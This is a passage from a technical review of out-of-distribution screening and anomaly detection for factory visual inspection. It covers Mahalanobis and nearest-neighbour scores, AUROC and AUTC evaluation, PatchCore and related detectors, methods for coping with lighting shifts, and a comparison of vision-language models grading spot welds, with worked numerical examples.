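Other methods look further inside the network. Just before the final layer, the network describes an image by a list of numbers, its features *f*(*x*). The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features are from the average for the nearest class, allowing for how they normally vary:

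D(x) = min_c √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)].

Here μ_c is the average feature list for class *c*, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.

Suppose there is one class with two features, which each have a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. For an image that differs from the average by *a* in one feature and *b* in the other, the formula becomes D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²)/0.36. An image with both features 2 above average has D² = 1.6/0.36 = 4.4, so D is 2.1. An image with one feature 2 above and the other 2 below has D² = 14.4/0.36 = 40, so D is 6.3. Both images are an ordinary distance of 2.8 from the average, but the second has a larger Mahalanobis distance because the two features usually rise and fall together, and in that image they don't.

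An average can be misleading when normal images form separate groups. If a class contains matt parts with a feature value near −3 and polished parts near +3, the average is 0, and an image at 0 would get a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no parts in the class have that value. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this by storing the features of the training images and taking the distance from the new image to the *k*th closest. For the image at 0, that distance is about 3. A larger *k* prevents one bad training image from making similar bad images look familiar, but it can make a rare, acceptable variant look strange.

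### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder compresses and rebuilds images, as the network for the vials did, and needs no classifier. For an image *x*, an encoder E and a decoder D give the residual r = x − D(E(x)). The simplest score is the average of r² over all pixels. The method fails when the network rebuilds an unusual image too well.

In *Industrial X-ray Image Analysis with Deep Neural Networks*, Lindgren and Zach (2022) trained a small autoencoder on patches of 192 by 192 pixels from X-ray images of accepted welds. They scored the residual in a sliding window of 9 by 9 pixels so that averaging would not hide a small flaw. With the false alarm rate held at 0.1% of good patches, the autoencoder found 50% of the high-contrast defects and 6% of the medium-contrast ones.

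Lindgren and Zach then pasted irregular pieces of unrelated photographs, such as pictures of motorbikes and flowers, into the good patches and trained the network to restore the original patches. Detection rose to 94% for high-contrast defects and 90% for medium-contrast defects, but reached only 26% for low-contrast defects, which a person might also miss.

An ordinary classifier trained on good and defective patches found only 24% of patches with an artificial elongated mark that was not in its training data, while the autoencoder found all of them. Adding the photograph pieces to the classifier's training data raised its rate to 86%. Much of the improvement therefore came from the pasted examples, which a factory could use with either design.

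The 0.1% false alarm rate corresponds to only three or four of the 3,480 good patches in the test. It also applies to each patch separately, so an image divided into 100 patches would raise a false alarm about 10% of the time if errors were independent.

Another weakness of this autoencoder as an input screen is that it reacts to cracked welds as well as to foreign objects. Lindgren and Zach tried a version that also learned to rebuild known defects, so that only unexpected content would stand out. It separated the images less well, but it still flagged a grid-like pattern that resembled neither a weld nor a known defect. For photographs of surfaces, *Deep-learning-based out-of-distribution data detection in visual inspection images* reports 90% detection with false alarms on 1% of good images, ten times the false-alarm rate in the X-ray study.

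### Hardware faults in a press shop

In *Implementation and Validation of non-semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), Jin, Schniertshauer and colleagues from the German institute Fraunhofer IAO and the carmaker Audi studied camera and lighting faults. They used 6,131 photographs of normal and defective parts from a press shop. They kept 20% of the photographs for testing and simulated six faults in those: black and white specks, defocus, motion blur, random noise, underexposure and overexposure. The lighting faults represented events such as a failed flash.

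Their method tests a batch of images. A network reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the values in the batch with those from training. For each number in the list, the test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

Z = max_v |F_training(v) − F_batch(v)|.

The test then calculates how likely a gap this large would be if both sets came from the same conditions. It raises an alarm if the probability is below 5%, or below a stricter limit when the test covers several numbers.

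With the full test set, this procedure detected all six faults with each of the four methods the researchers used to reduce the images. It was less reliable with smaller batches. When the test used the classifier's output probabilities, it detected blur with a batch of 50 images but needed 600 to detect overexposure. With 500 images, the calculated probability for overexposure was still 55%, which gave no sign of a fault.

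At one photograph every five seconds, a batch of 600 images takes 50 minutes to collect. That is far too slow for detecting a flash that fails outright, which a brightness check would catch on the first frame. The batch test is more useful for small, lasting changes that leave each image within its limits. It is poorly suited to occasional faults, because one black image in a hundred can move the cumulative curve by at most 0.01, while chance alone can produce a gap of about 0.06 in a batch of 600.

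The alarm also does not identify the cause. A batch containing only faulty parts triggered it, and so did photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Jin and colleagues count the alarm for the faulty batch as a success, since it could reveal a broken press. But a technician who gets the alarm still has to find out whether to repair the press or the camera.

### Near and far unfamiliar objects

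Most research on OOD scores uses everyday photographs. ICONIC-444 provides an industrial test with 3.1 million images in 444 classes, 387 of food and 57 of other material. A camera in a prototype sorting machine photographed the objects as they fell in front of a uniform blue background. Krumpl and colleagues defined four classification tasks: 7 types of almond product, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seed and kernel, and 324 classes of undamaged food.

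Each task has four sets of OOD images. The near set contains other food classes. For the largest task, these are damaged, substandard or unwanted items such as nut shells, so the test is close to defect inspection. The far set contains non-food objects such as glass and stones. The third set contains unrelated public photographs. The fourth is synthetic and imitates camera and data faults with 25 kinds of image, including plain black, plain white and random noise.

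Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 scoring methods on two network designs, each trained three times per task. Besides AUROC, they reported the share of OOD images each method wrongly accepts when its threshold keeps 99% of the familiar ones. Researchers usually keep 95%, but discarding 5% of good product is rarely acceptable in practice. The table gives the average share at 99%.

| Method | Near | Far | Unrelated photographs | Synthetic |
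|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 87.8% | 82.5% | 75.8% | 79.7% |
| Energy | 78.7% | 69.8% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.3% | 58.3% | 35.5% | 32.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.5% | 57.9% | 39.0% | 35.1% |
| GRAM | 54.6% | 36.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

GRAM performed best in every category. It arranges a network layer's responses to an image in a matrix F, with one row per visual pattern, and multiplies F by its transpose to get G = FFᵀ. The entries of G show which patterns occur together and how strongly. The OOD score measures how far these values differ from those in training across several layers. Methods that used the network's inner features generally did better than those that used only its outputs.

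GRAM almost solved the easy cases, but it still accepted more than half of the near OOD images, despite an AUROC of 88% on them. Some errors, such as confusing blanched peanuts with almonds, are understandable, but in the almond task GRAM also accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts on one of the networks, even at the more lenient 95% setting.

These results may even overstate how well some methods perform. Krumpl and colleagues tuned the adjustable methods on images from six non-food classes, which they then left out of the test. A factory may have no images of the foreign objects it will encounter to use for tuning.

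Larger networks did not consistently help. Methods using CLIP, a 2021 model that links pictures with text, did worse, but this is weak evidence about current models. The ranking of methods also depends on the images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the best methods modified the network's internal activations, but these methods did poorly on ICONIC-444. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the features of the sorting machine's uniform images form compact groups, which suit methods based on distances and statistics. A factory should therefore compare methods on its own images before choosing one.

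### Scoring a screen

In the Renault weld challenge, Confiance AI scored the detection of unfit images as 0.7 times the AUROC on real images plus 0.3 times the AUROC on synthetic ones. This gives more weight to faults that occurred in practice. Even so, a system that ranked the synthetic images perfectly and the real ones at random would score 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a system could get full marks on this part even if its threshold were so high that it never returned UNKNOWN. The challenge's separate performance score penalizes UNKNOWN verdicts, but it uses the ordinary test images.

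Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that AUROC measures how much the scores of familiar and OOD images overlap, but not how far apart they are. A screen with barely separated scores has little room for error in its threshold. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1. At each threshold *t*, one calculates the share of familiar images wrongly flagged, FPR(t), and the share of OOD images missed, FNR(t). AUTC averages the areas under these two curves:

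AUTC = ½ [∫₀¹ FPR(t) dt + ∫₀¹ FNR(t) dt].

A lower AUTC is better. The area under the FPR curve equals the average score of the familiar images, and the area under the FNR curve equals 1 minus the average score of the OOD images. AUTC therefore depends only on the gap between the two averages.

Suppose screen A gives two familiar images scores of 0.48 and 0.49 and two OOD images 0.51 and 0.52. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its AUTC is 0.485, close to the 0.5 of a random score. Screen B gives four familiar images 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, and four OOD images 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. It ranks one of the 16 pairs wrongly, so its AUROC is lower, at 0.94, but its AUTC is better, at 0.20. If an ageing lamp added 0.03 to every score, screen A would flag both its familiar images at a threshold of 0.5, while screen B would still flag only one of its four.

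The example also shows that AUTC depends on the scale of the scores. Stretching screen A's range from 0.48–0.52 to 0–1 would reduce its AUTC to 0.125 without changing any decisions, provided the threshold moved too. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity. It matters for Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances, which have no upper limit and must be converted to the 0–1 range. AUTC also gives false alarms and misses equal weight, so Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting the two areas separately.

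Their other recommendation, which is more useful to a factory, is to fix one threshold without using the final test images, then report the errors at that threshold for every kind of OOD image. They did this for ODIN, a method based on the maximum class probability, with a network trained on small everyday pictures. With false alarms held at 5%, ODIN missed 4% of images from one unfamiliar collection and 51% from another. Choosing a new threshold for each collection, as is common in research, would have hidden much of that difference. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, also calls the choice of threshold critical in real applications.

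A "false positive rate" can refer to opposite errors in different papers, so comparing published rates requires checking how each paper defines "positive." Krumpl and colleagues count an accepted OOD image as a false positive, whereas Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use the term for a familiar image wrongly flagged.

### Stopping wrong verdicts or unfamiliar images

All these measures assume that a screen should separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that its purpose should instead be to stop wrong verdicts, so its score should count both the wrong verdicts and the correct ones it stops.

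They argue, in part, that nobody can say exactly where "unfamiliar" begins. In one of their examples, brightening the images reduced a network's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but it still classified more than 80% of them correctly. Labelling all of those images OOD would be arbitrary, but anyone who knows an image's true class can tell whether the network's verdict is wrong.

In the other part, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels. They combined three collections of small pictures with new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks, for 54 tests on two network designs. In more than half of the tests with new classes, the detector let through over 7% of the network's wrong verdicts, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. The results were worse for blurred, brightened or pixelated images, where the detector also blocked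 many correct verdicts. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether the researchers scored them on detecting unfamiliar images or wrong verdicts.

On a production line, though, counting wrong verdicts can treat a verdict as correct even when the image shows nothing of the part. Suppose the flash fails, the classifier calls every black frame "good", and 98% of the parts are in fact good. Then 98% of the verdicts count as correct, and a screen that stopped those frames would be penalized, even though the other 2% of verdicts are escapes. The count is right only if the test labels a black frame "cannot be judged", and that requires a rule about which images are fit.

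Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, provide a way to keep both aims. They set two requirements for the images that a detector accepts:

- Every accepted image must lie within the operating domain that people have specified.
- Every accepted image must be one on which the network is certain of its prediction.

Engineers can check these requirements independently. For the operating domain, they collect images from outside the written conditions and count how many the screen accepts.

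To assess certainty, Cheng and colleagues suggest making many small random changes to an image and checking whether the prediction stays the same, rather than relying on the network's own confidence, which may be too high. A clear, well-placed photograph of a borderline weld could fail this check even if it meets every written condition. A stable prediction can still be wrong, so they also call for evidence that the error rate among accepted images is below an agreed limit. That evidence directly addresses Guérin and colleagues' concern.

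A screen that rejected every image would meet both requirements, so the factory also has to count the correct verdicts the screen blocks. Dario and colleagues counted these for their runway images. On the ordinary test set, the network was wrong on 20.2% of images. The screen based on brightness and similar measurements stopped errors on 4.1% of all images and blocked correct results on 15.0%. A monitor using the network's internal features stopped errors on 4.0% and blocked correct results on only 6.6%.

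Heavy random noise reversed the result. The network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the internal monitor stopped errors on only 4.7%, while the simple screen rejected every image. The internal monitor had less of a downside on ordinary images, but it could not replace a check on the image itself. Dario and colleagues therefore apply the written conditions first, then the image measurements, and use the internal monitor only on the remaining images. On the ordinary test set, all three together stopped about half the errors but blocked correct results on 31% of images, which they consider too high for safety-critical use.

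## Detecting defects from good parts, and telling defects from changed conditions

After an image passes input screening, the station must still determine whether the part is good. Where defects are too rare to train a classifier, an anomaly detector trained on images of good parts can do this. It works well while the lamp, camera and fixture stay as they were during training. When the lamp fades, images of good parts also differ from the training images, and correcting for the fading can remove signs of real defects.

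### Learning without defects

Kaulen, Luipers and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-Aided Quality Inspection of Plastic Injection Molding Parts*, built an inspection cell for transparent plastic rings. They had 118 good rings and had to make 32 defective ones, with scratches, cracks, dots, deformation and missing features. A robot arm holds each ring in front of the camera in eight poses. Because the gripper always hides part of the ring, the arm then puts it down, grips it at another point and repeats the poses. Each of the 16 views has its own detector, trained only on good rings. The system rejects a ring if at least two of its 16 images score above the threshold.

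With 94 good rings for training, the best setting caught every defective ring and passed 91% of the good rings kept back for testing, though that was only 21 of 23. Kaulen and colleagues used the same defective rings to choose the threshold, setting it to the highest value that still caught them all. That choice guaranteed the perfect detection rate, and the cell might miss other kinds of defects.

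Training a detector only on images of good parts means nobody has to list the possible defects in advance or collect hundreds of pictures of each. But the detector can't name what it finds, and it treats everything in the training images as good. It will therefore flag acceptable variants missing from those images and treat a defect as normal if a defective part was included by mistake.

### PatchCore step by step

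Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced PatchCore in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*. It is a detector of the library kind, and later researchers still build on it and compare their methods with it. PatchCore stores descriptions of good patches, which it gets from an unchanged network that learned to classify everyday photographs. Such a network's successive layers progress from edges and textures to whole objects. PatchCore takes its features from two middle layers, because the last layers are too closely tied to everyday objects and retain little information about location. It averages each patch's features with those of its immediate neighbours, in a three-by-three square, which adds some context and makes small shifts matter less.

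The feature lists from all the good images form the memory bank. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) gives typical sizes of 784 patches for an image of 224 by 224 pixels and about 200,000 lists for 200 to 300 training images. Searching all the lists for every new patch is slow, and many of them are near-duplicates.

PatchCore therefore keeps a small subset, called a coreset. It looks for the subset *C* of the bank *M* that minimises the largest gap,

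max_(m in M) min_(n in C) ‖m − n‖,

which is the distance from the worst-covered original patch to its nearest kept patch. An exact solution would take far too long, so PatchCore builds the subset greedily, each time adding the patch farthest from everything kept so far. As *LUMIN* (2026) explains, this limits how far any original patch can lie from a kept one, whereas random selection gives no such limit and may leave out a rare but acceptable surface. The price is a distance calculation between all pairs of patches, about 40 billion for a bank of 200,000. Roth and colleagues reduce the work by first compressing the feature lists with random projections.

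To score a new image, PatchCore finds the nearest bank entry for each patch *p* and takes the largest of these distances:

s* = max_p min_(m in C) ‖p − m‖.

One bad patch is enough to make a part defective, which is why PatchCore uses the maximum and not the average. It then multiplies s* by a weight that depends on the entry *m** nearest to the worst patch:

w = 1 − e^(s*) / Σₙ e^(‖p − n‖),

where *n* runs over *m** and its closest neighbours in the bank.

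In a small example, each patch has two features, and PatchCore must keep three of these six good patches: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (7, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 3). If it starts with (0, 0), it next adds the farthest patch, (8, 0), at a distance of 8. Of the remaining patches, (0, 1), (1, 0) and (7, 0) are each 1 away from a kept patch, but (4, 3) is 5 away from both, so PatchCore adds it third. Every discarded patch is then within 1 of a kept one.

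Suppose a new image has patches (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 6). Their distances to the nearest entry are 0, 0 and 3, so s* = 3. The third patch is closest to (4, 3) and is √52 ≈ 7.2 away from the other two entries. The weight is 1 − e³/(e³ + 2e^7.2) = 0.99, so the final score is 2.98. If the other two entries had also been 3 away, the weight would have been 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and the score 2. The same distance from a good patch therefore gives a lower score when that kind of patch is common than when it is rare.

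The example also shows a risk in the greedy selection, which kept (4, 3) because that patch was unlike the others. If (4, 3) had come from a scratched part among the training images, PatchCore would have kept the scratch and given similar scratches a low score. The weight offsets this only slightly.

Roth and colleagues tested PatchCore on MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of 15 products and materials. Keeping 1% of the bank lowered the average AUROC only from 99.1% to 99.0% and cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds. With a quarter of the bank, PatchCore misclassified 42 of 1,725 test images, using a threshold set from the test labels. A factory would not have those labels, so PatchCore would probably make more errors in production.

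Other versions combine the distances differently. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* leaves out the weight and averages the distances to the nine nearest entries, so that one odd entry has less influence. Muhamath's detector averages the five worst patches. Muhamath also points out that searching the whole bank ignores position. A patch can match a good patch from another part of the product, which helps when products lie at different angles but can cause the detector to miss a misplaced component.

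### Other kinds of detector

PaDiM, the detector in the ring cell, replaces the bank with an average feature list and a covariance matrix for each position in the image, calculated over all good images. It scores a new patch by its Mahalanobis distance from the average at that position. A screw head where there should be bare metal therefore scores high, even if the screw head is perfect. The method works only when every part appears in the same place, which the robot arm ensures for the rings. The best PaDiM result that Roth and colleagues list for MVTec AD is an AUROC of 97.9%.

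A student–teacher detector compares the features produced by two networks. The teacher is pretrained and stays fixed, while the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's features using only images of good parts. Their features therefore match on new good parts but usually differ on defects, and the size of the difference is the anomaly score. In a version called reverse distillation, the student takes the teacher's compressed output and reconstructs the teacher's earlier features from it. The method fails if the student also reproduces the teacher's features well on unfamiliar surfaces, because defects then get low scores too.

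Reconstruction detectors, such as those for the vials and the X-rayed welds, score a part by how badly the network rebuilds it. According to *LiZAD* (2026), a network may rebuild a defect too well because its decoder is very capable or because the defect shares simple patterns, such as edges, with good parts.

Recent detectors often use features from foundation models, large networks trained on huge image collections without labels for any particular task. *Exploring Intrinsic Normal Prototypes within a Single Image for Universal Anomaly Detection* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents one such detector, INP-Former, which draws its examples of good surface from the image under test. A foundation model extracts features from each patch of the image, and a trained module condenses them into six prototypes, each a weighted mixture of those features. A decoder then rebuilds every patch from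 the prototypes alone. Since most of a defective part is usually fine, the prototypes mainly represent good surface, and the decoder rebuilds the defect badly. The prototypes also match the image's lighting and pose, whereas stored examples may not.

Luo and colleagues report that INP-Former reaches an AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD with a single model for all 15 categories. In *Reproducing INP-Former*, Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026) got the same figure, but 63.4% on MVTec AD 2, a harder successor. Changed lighting explains little of the drop, since the AUROC was only 68.2% on the images with regular lighting. INP-Former also fails when its prototypes include a defect. Luo and colleagues found that a misplaced transistor looked so much like the background that INP-Former treated it as good surface.

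### Showing parts to a general vision-language model

General vision-language models, such as the one that looks for stray screws in the motor-soldering cell, might need no training for the task, though grading a weld is harder than spotting a stray screw. *IAD-R1* (2025) describes two usual ways of testing them. The model gets the picture and a written question, either alone or with a picture of one good part.

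Yang, Cai and colleagues tested this in *Closed-loop weld lobe development in resistance spot welding using large language models* (November 2026). They used photographs of the front and back of 495 steel spot welds, each of which was acceptable, undersized or spoiled by expulsion, which occurs when the current is too high. They set aside 24 welds, eight from each class, as labelled examples. They then scored a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the other 471, first without the examples and then with them.

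| Model | Examples | Overall accuracy | Acceptable welds recognised | Undersized welds recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | None | 70.5% | 72.0% | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None | 84.1% | 86.9% | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 | None | 49.7% | 47.4% | 6 of 13 |
| Gemma | 24 | 49.9% | 49.4% | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 60.1% | 57.2% | 12 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 | 24 | 66.2% | 64.8% | 13 of 13 |

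Overall accuracy is misleading here because 435 of the 471 welds were acceptable. A program that called every weld acceptable would score 92.4%, more than any model in the study. Without examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest accuracy of the three models and passed all 13 undersized welds as acceptable. With examples, it recognised 12 of them but called 43% of the acceptable welds defective.

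Yang and colleagues also trained a small conventional image network. Trained on the same 24 welds, it reached 67.5%, slightly above all three language models. Trained on four fifths of the whole collection at a time, it reached 90.9%. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 with examples recognised both kinds of defective weld more often than either version of the network did.

When given examples, GPT-5.6 would send about 153 good welds to an operator along with at most 36 defective ones. That might be tolerable for a small batch of critical parts but would overwhelm operators in a body shop. The result is also based on 13 undersized welds and 23 with expulsion, and stronger models may do better. Sixteen of the 24 examples were defective, so using a language model this way still requires some defects to show it.

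### What a change of lighting does to the score

All detectors trained on good parts rely on new good images resembling the training images. In *Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when they don't by digitally altering the test images of MVTec AD. PatchCore's AUROC fell from 98.8% to 91.9% with changed brightness, to 80.2% with random noise and to 60.9% with a severe loss of contrast. On Real-IAD, a collection with 30 kinds of object, the loss of contrast reduced it from 90.4% to 49.7%, which is no better than chance.

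Raising the threshold is not enough, because scores rise by different amounts for different patches, as Liao and colleagues point out. In the small example, suppose a dimmer lamp moves every patch by (0, −3). A good part with patches (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 3) used to score 0, but now each of its patches lies 3 from the nearest stored patch. The defective part's worst patch moves from (4, 6) to (4, 3), where it matches a stored good patch, and its other two patches are now 3 away. Leaving the weight aside, both parts score 3, so no threshold can separate them.

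### Training on varied images

The simplest remedy is to make copies of the good training images and alter them in the ways that conditions might change. If the detector uses a memory bank, adding these copies to it allows a good part photographed in dimmer light, for example, to find a match. If the detector has trainable parameters, engineers can instead train it to produce similar features for the original and the altered copy.

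Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) used the first approach in *SuperADD*, their entry to a public competition on MVTec AD 2. They multiplied the pixel values of each training image by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 to imitate longer and shorter exposures, then filled a bank like PatchCore's with features from the foundation model DINOv3. But they applied the factor after a normalisation step that subtracts an average value, so a factor above 1 made bright pixels brighter and dark pixels darker, which is closer to a change of contrast than of exposure.

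Roming and colleagues used pixel-level F1, which combines precision and recall, to score how well the detector outlined defects. The score was 57.4% under the training lighting and 54.4% on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar lighting. An earlier version of the detector without these changes fell from 47.8% to 43.2%. The smaller drop is encouraging, but they changed several other things at once and did not measure the effect of the altered images separately. For drinks cans, whose shiny metal reflects the lamp, the score fell from 11.6% to 0.4%.

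Liao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, testing GNL against RD4AD, a standard reverse-distillation detector. GNL trains the same kind of detector to give consistent features for altered copies of good images. The table gives the AUROCs of both on MVTec AD, along with those of PatchCore and RoDA, Liao and colleagues' own method.

| Detector | Unaltered | Noise | Blur | Brightness | Contrast |
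|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD4AD | 98.5% | 78.1% | 89.5% | 86.6% | 62.0% |
| GNL | 98.0% | 83.3% | 95.2% | 93.6% | 86.5% |
| PatchCore | 98.8% | 80.2% | 91.2% | 91.9% | 60.9% |
| RoDA | 98.8% | 87.9% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 84.5% |

GNL's largest gain over RD4AD is under loss of contrast, where it also beats RoDA. Liao and colleagues attributed this to GNL's training, which includes automatic contrast adjustment. GNL did worse than RD4AD on Real-IAD's blurred images, at 73.8% against 79.6%, and also lost nearly three points on the unaltered images.

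Varied training images are useful to a factory when its engineers know what is likely to change. The written operating conditions already specify much of this. For example, if they allow the average grey level to vary from 80 to 170, the training images should cover that range.

### Aligning the features with new conditions

RoDA, short for Robust Distribution Alignment, leaves the training alone and adjusts the detector once images from the new conditions are available. It starts with an ordinary PatchCore bank. Liao and colleagues then take a set of new images without labels, some of which may show defects, and add rotated copies for variety. They calculate the distance C_ij between every new patch *i* and every bank entry *j*, and look for pairing weights γ_ij that minimise the total

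Σᵢⱼ γ_ij C_ij,

on condition that every new patch has the same total weight, and so does every bank entry. This is an optimal transport problem, like supplying a set of shops from a set of warehouses at the lowest total cost. An added smoothing term makes it quick to solve.

The condition matters because the nearest entry can be the wrong one. Suppose the lamp moves the good patches (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 3) by (0, −5). The third ends up at (4, −2), which is about 4.5 from both (0, 0) and (8, 0) but 5 from its true counterpart, so a nearest-neighbour search would pair it wrongly. Pairing all three patches with their true counterparts gives a total distance of 15, and every other one-to-one pairing gives more than 18, so the transport calculation finds the correct pairing.

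The same condition also forces defective patches to be paired with good entries, and pulling them towards those entries would erase the defects. Pairings of defective patches tend to be weak, so RoDA rounds the weights to keep only the strongest pairings. It then adjusts a few parameters in the network's normalisation layers to shorten the distances in those pairings, and scores new images as PatchCore does.

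The rounding misses some defects. Of 376 defective patches that Liao and colleagues tracked, 176 still had a pairing without the rotated copies. Including the copies reduced that number to 61, or about one in six of the patches.

RoDA raised PatchCore's average AUROC over the four disturbances from 81.1% to 91.3% on MVTec AD and from 62.3% to 71.0% on Real-IAD. It was adjusted on a fifth of the altered test images and scored on the rest. Both sets had the same artificial disturbance at the same severity, so the experiment resembles a lamp that dims once and stays dim, and a lamp that varies from hour to hour would be a harder test.

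*SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) needs far fewer images, but someone must confirm that the parts in them are good. It compares the features of up to eight good images from the new lot, position by position. It treats any direction in which the good images differ as harmless variation and removes it from later images.

Suppose two good images have features (2, 0) and (4, 0) at some position. Their average is (3, 0), and they differ only in the first feature. A new patch with features (7, 5) differs from the average by (4, 5). SPARC removes the 4 but keeps the difference in the second feature, leaving the patch at (3, 5). A defect at (9, 0), which affects only the first feature, would become (3, 0) and be indistinguishable from the average.

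On MVTec AD 2, SPARC raised PatchCore's AUROC from 68.7% to 83.6%. The gain was smaller on AeBAD-S, which contains photographs of aircraft engine blades with real changes in lighting and viewpoint, where AUROC rose from 64.1% to 66.3%. AUROC fell by 0.3 points on one collection without deliberate changes and rose by 4.0 points on another.

The method removes only variation within the new lot, so if the lamp has dimmed equally for all eight images, most of that change stays in the features. Eight images can differ in at most seven directions, while the smaller foundation models produce 384 features for each patch. If defects were equally likely to point in any direction, SPARC would remove about 2% of their squared size on average. Han and colleagues warn that real features are not so evenly spread, so this average is no guarantee for any particular defect.

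### Splitting the departure in two

ShiftSplit-AD, Muhamath's method, needs no images from the new conditions. It uses the direction of each patch's departure, which the ordinary score discards. For each of the 256 patches in an image, it subtracts the nearest bank entry and writes the difference as a row of a matrix R. It then looks for two matrices, L and S, that together approximate R and minimise

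½‖R − L − S‖² + 10‖L‖⁎ + 8 Σᵢ ‖Sᵢ‖.

The term ‖L‖⁎ is the sum of L's singular values, which is small when the rows of L point in only a few directions. The last term adds up the lengths of the rows of S, so it favours an S in which most rows are zero. Muhamath initially expected the broad effect of a lamp to go into L and the local effect of a scratch into S. The detector averages the five longest rows of S and ignores L.

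The two penalties determine whether a departure from the bank goes into S or L. Suppose one patch departs by a distance of 30 and all the others match the bank exactly. The minimum then puts the departure in S, where the penalty shortens it to 22, and leaves L empty. If two patches depart by 30 in the same direction, the minimum puts the departure in L and leaves S empty. Real patches rarely move in exactly the same direction, so the boundary is less sharp in practice. Even so, a defect does not have to be large for L to absorb it.

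On the noisy bottles described earlier, ShiftSplit-AD cut the share of good bottles over the threshold from 100% to the intended 5%, but Muhamath had used those bottles to choose the settings. ShiftSplit-AD raised the AUROC on AeBAD-S from 67.8% to 72.9% with the same settings.

That average includes a loss on one of the four types of blade damage. The AUROC rose by 10 to 13 points for three types but fell from 88.9% to 78.0% for the fourth, called breakdown. On four MVTec AD categories that were not used in the design, the average fell from 98.9% to 91.3% on unaltered images and from 98.8% to 89.3% on noisy ones. Giving L a quarter of the weight in the score recovered most of this loss but lost some of the gain on the blades.

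Muhamath's measurements on the bottles help explain the losses. Capturing 90% of the squared size of the departures takes 68 directions for undisturbed good bottles, 48 for noisy good ones and 43 for defective ones. Defects are thus at least as concentrated in a few directions as noise is, so concentration cannot be used to tell them apart. Noise spreads over modestly more of the image, with 80% of the squared size held in 174 patches for noisy bottles and 142 for defective ones. Muhamath concludes that a factory should not use the S score by default.

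### Defects that look like a change of conditions

Some defects affect the whole surface of a part or every part in a batch. Paint can come out too matt, a heat treatment can discolour the metal, and a supplier can deliver the wrong grade of plastic. The remedies for changed lighting rely on defects being small compared with the image or rare in the batch. When neither is true, these remedies can remove the differences that would reveal the defect.

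Varying the training images can make a detector miss defects if the alterations are poorly chosen. A detector that has learned to accept images 20% darker will also tend to accept a part whose surface is 20% darker. Roth and colleagues did not alter their training images, because doing so requires knowing which changes leave a good part good. Roming and colleagues report that their detector reliably finds large defects, such as a piece of fabric laid on top of other fabric. In that example, the detector can compare the piece with the normal fabric around it, and the edge of the piece is visible. If the whole roll had the wrong weave, there would be no such edge or normal surroundings, and their results don't include a test of a defect that covers the whole image.

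RoDA is more exposed to a bad batch. If all the images used for the adjustment show matt paint, the matt patches have no weaker pairings than the rest, so the rounding cannot separate them. The adjustment would then treat matt paint as normal. The count of 376 defective patches is a check on whether defects affect the adjustment when most of the surroundings are good. Liao and colleagues' main experiments do not include a batch in which every part has the same defect.

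Muhamath names large and global defects as a limitation of ShiftSplit-AD but gives no separate results for them. The drop in performance on breakdown damage shows that the method can remove a real defect, but not that the size of the damage was the cause. SPARC has some protection because a person confirms that the calibration parts are good and could notice matt paint while doing so. Han and colleagues also measure how far anomalies overlap with the directions that SPARC removes, which is the right quantity to measure. But if a defect varies in strength across the eight calibration parts and the person overlooks it on all of them, SPARC would still treat it as harmless variation.

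Some detectors compare the images in a batch with one another instead of with a bank, so they can miss a defect that several images share. *Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI with 2D Foundation Models* (2026) describes how similar anomalies in several scans become one another's nearest neighbours, which lowers their anomaly scores. The CoDeGraph method looks for groups of images that share such a pattern and leaves the suspicious patches out of the comparison. It could not help if every image had the defect, because there would be no good patches to compare with.

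Liang and Osorio Rivera tested the effect of defect size, though for INP-Former rather than a lighting remedy. They expected large defects to be harder to detect because they leave less good surface for the prototypes. Instead, scores rose with defect area, and small defects were missed most often. Of the 250 defective images with the smallest defects in MVTec AD, only 63.6% scored above a threshold set two standard deviations above the average score for good images. The trend may partly reflect differences between products, and because it comes from ordinary defects, it is weak evidence of how the method would score a defect that leaves no good surface.

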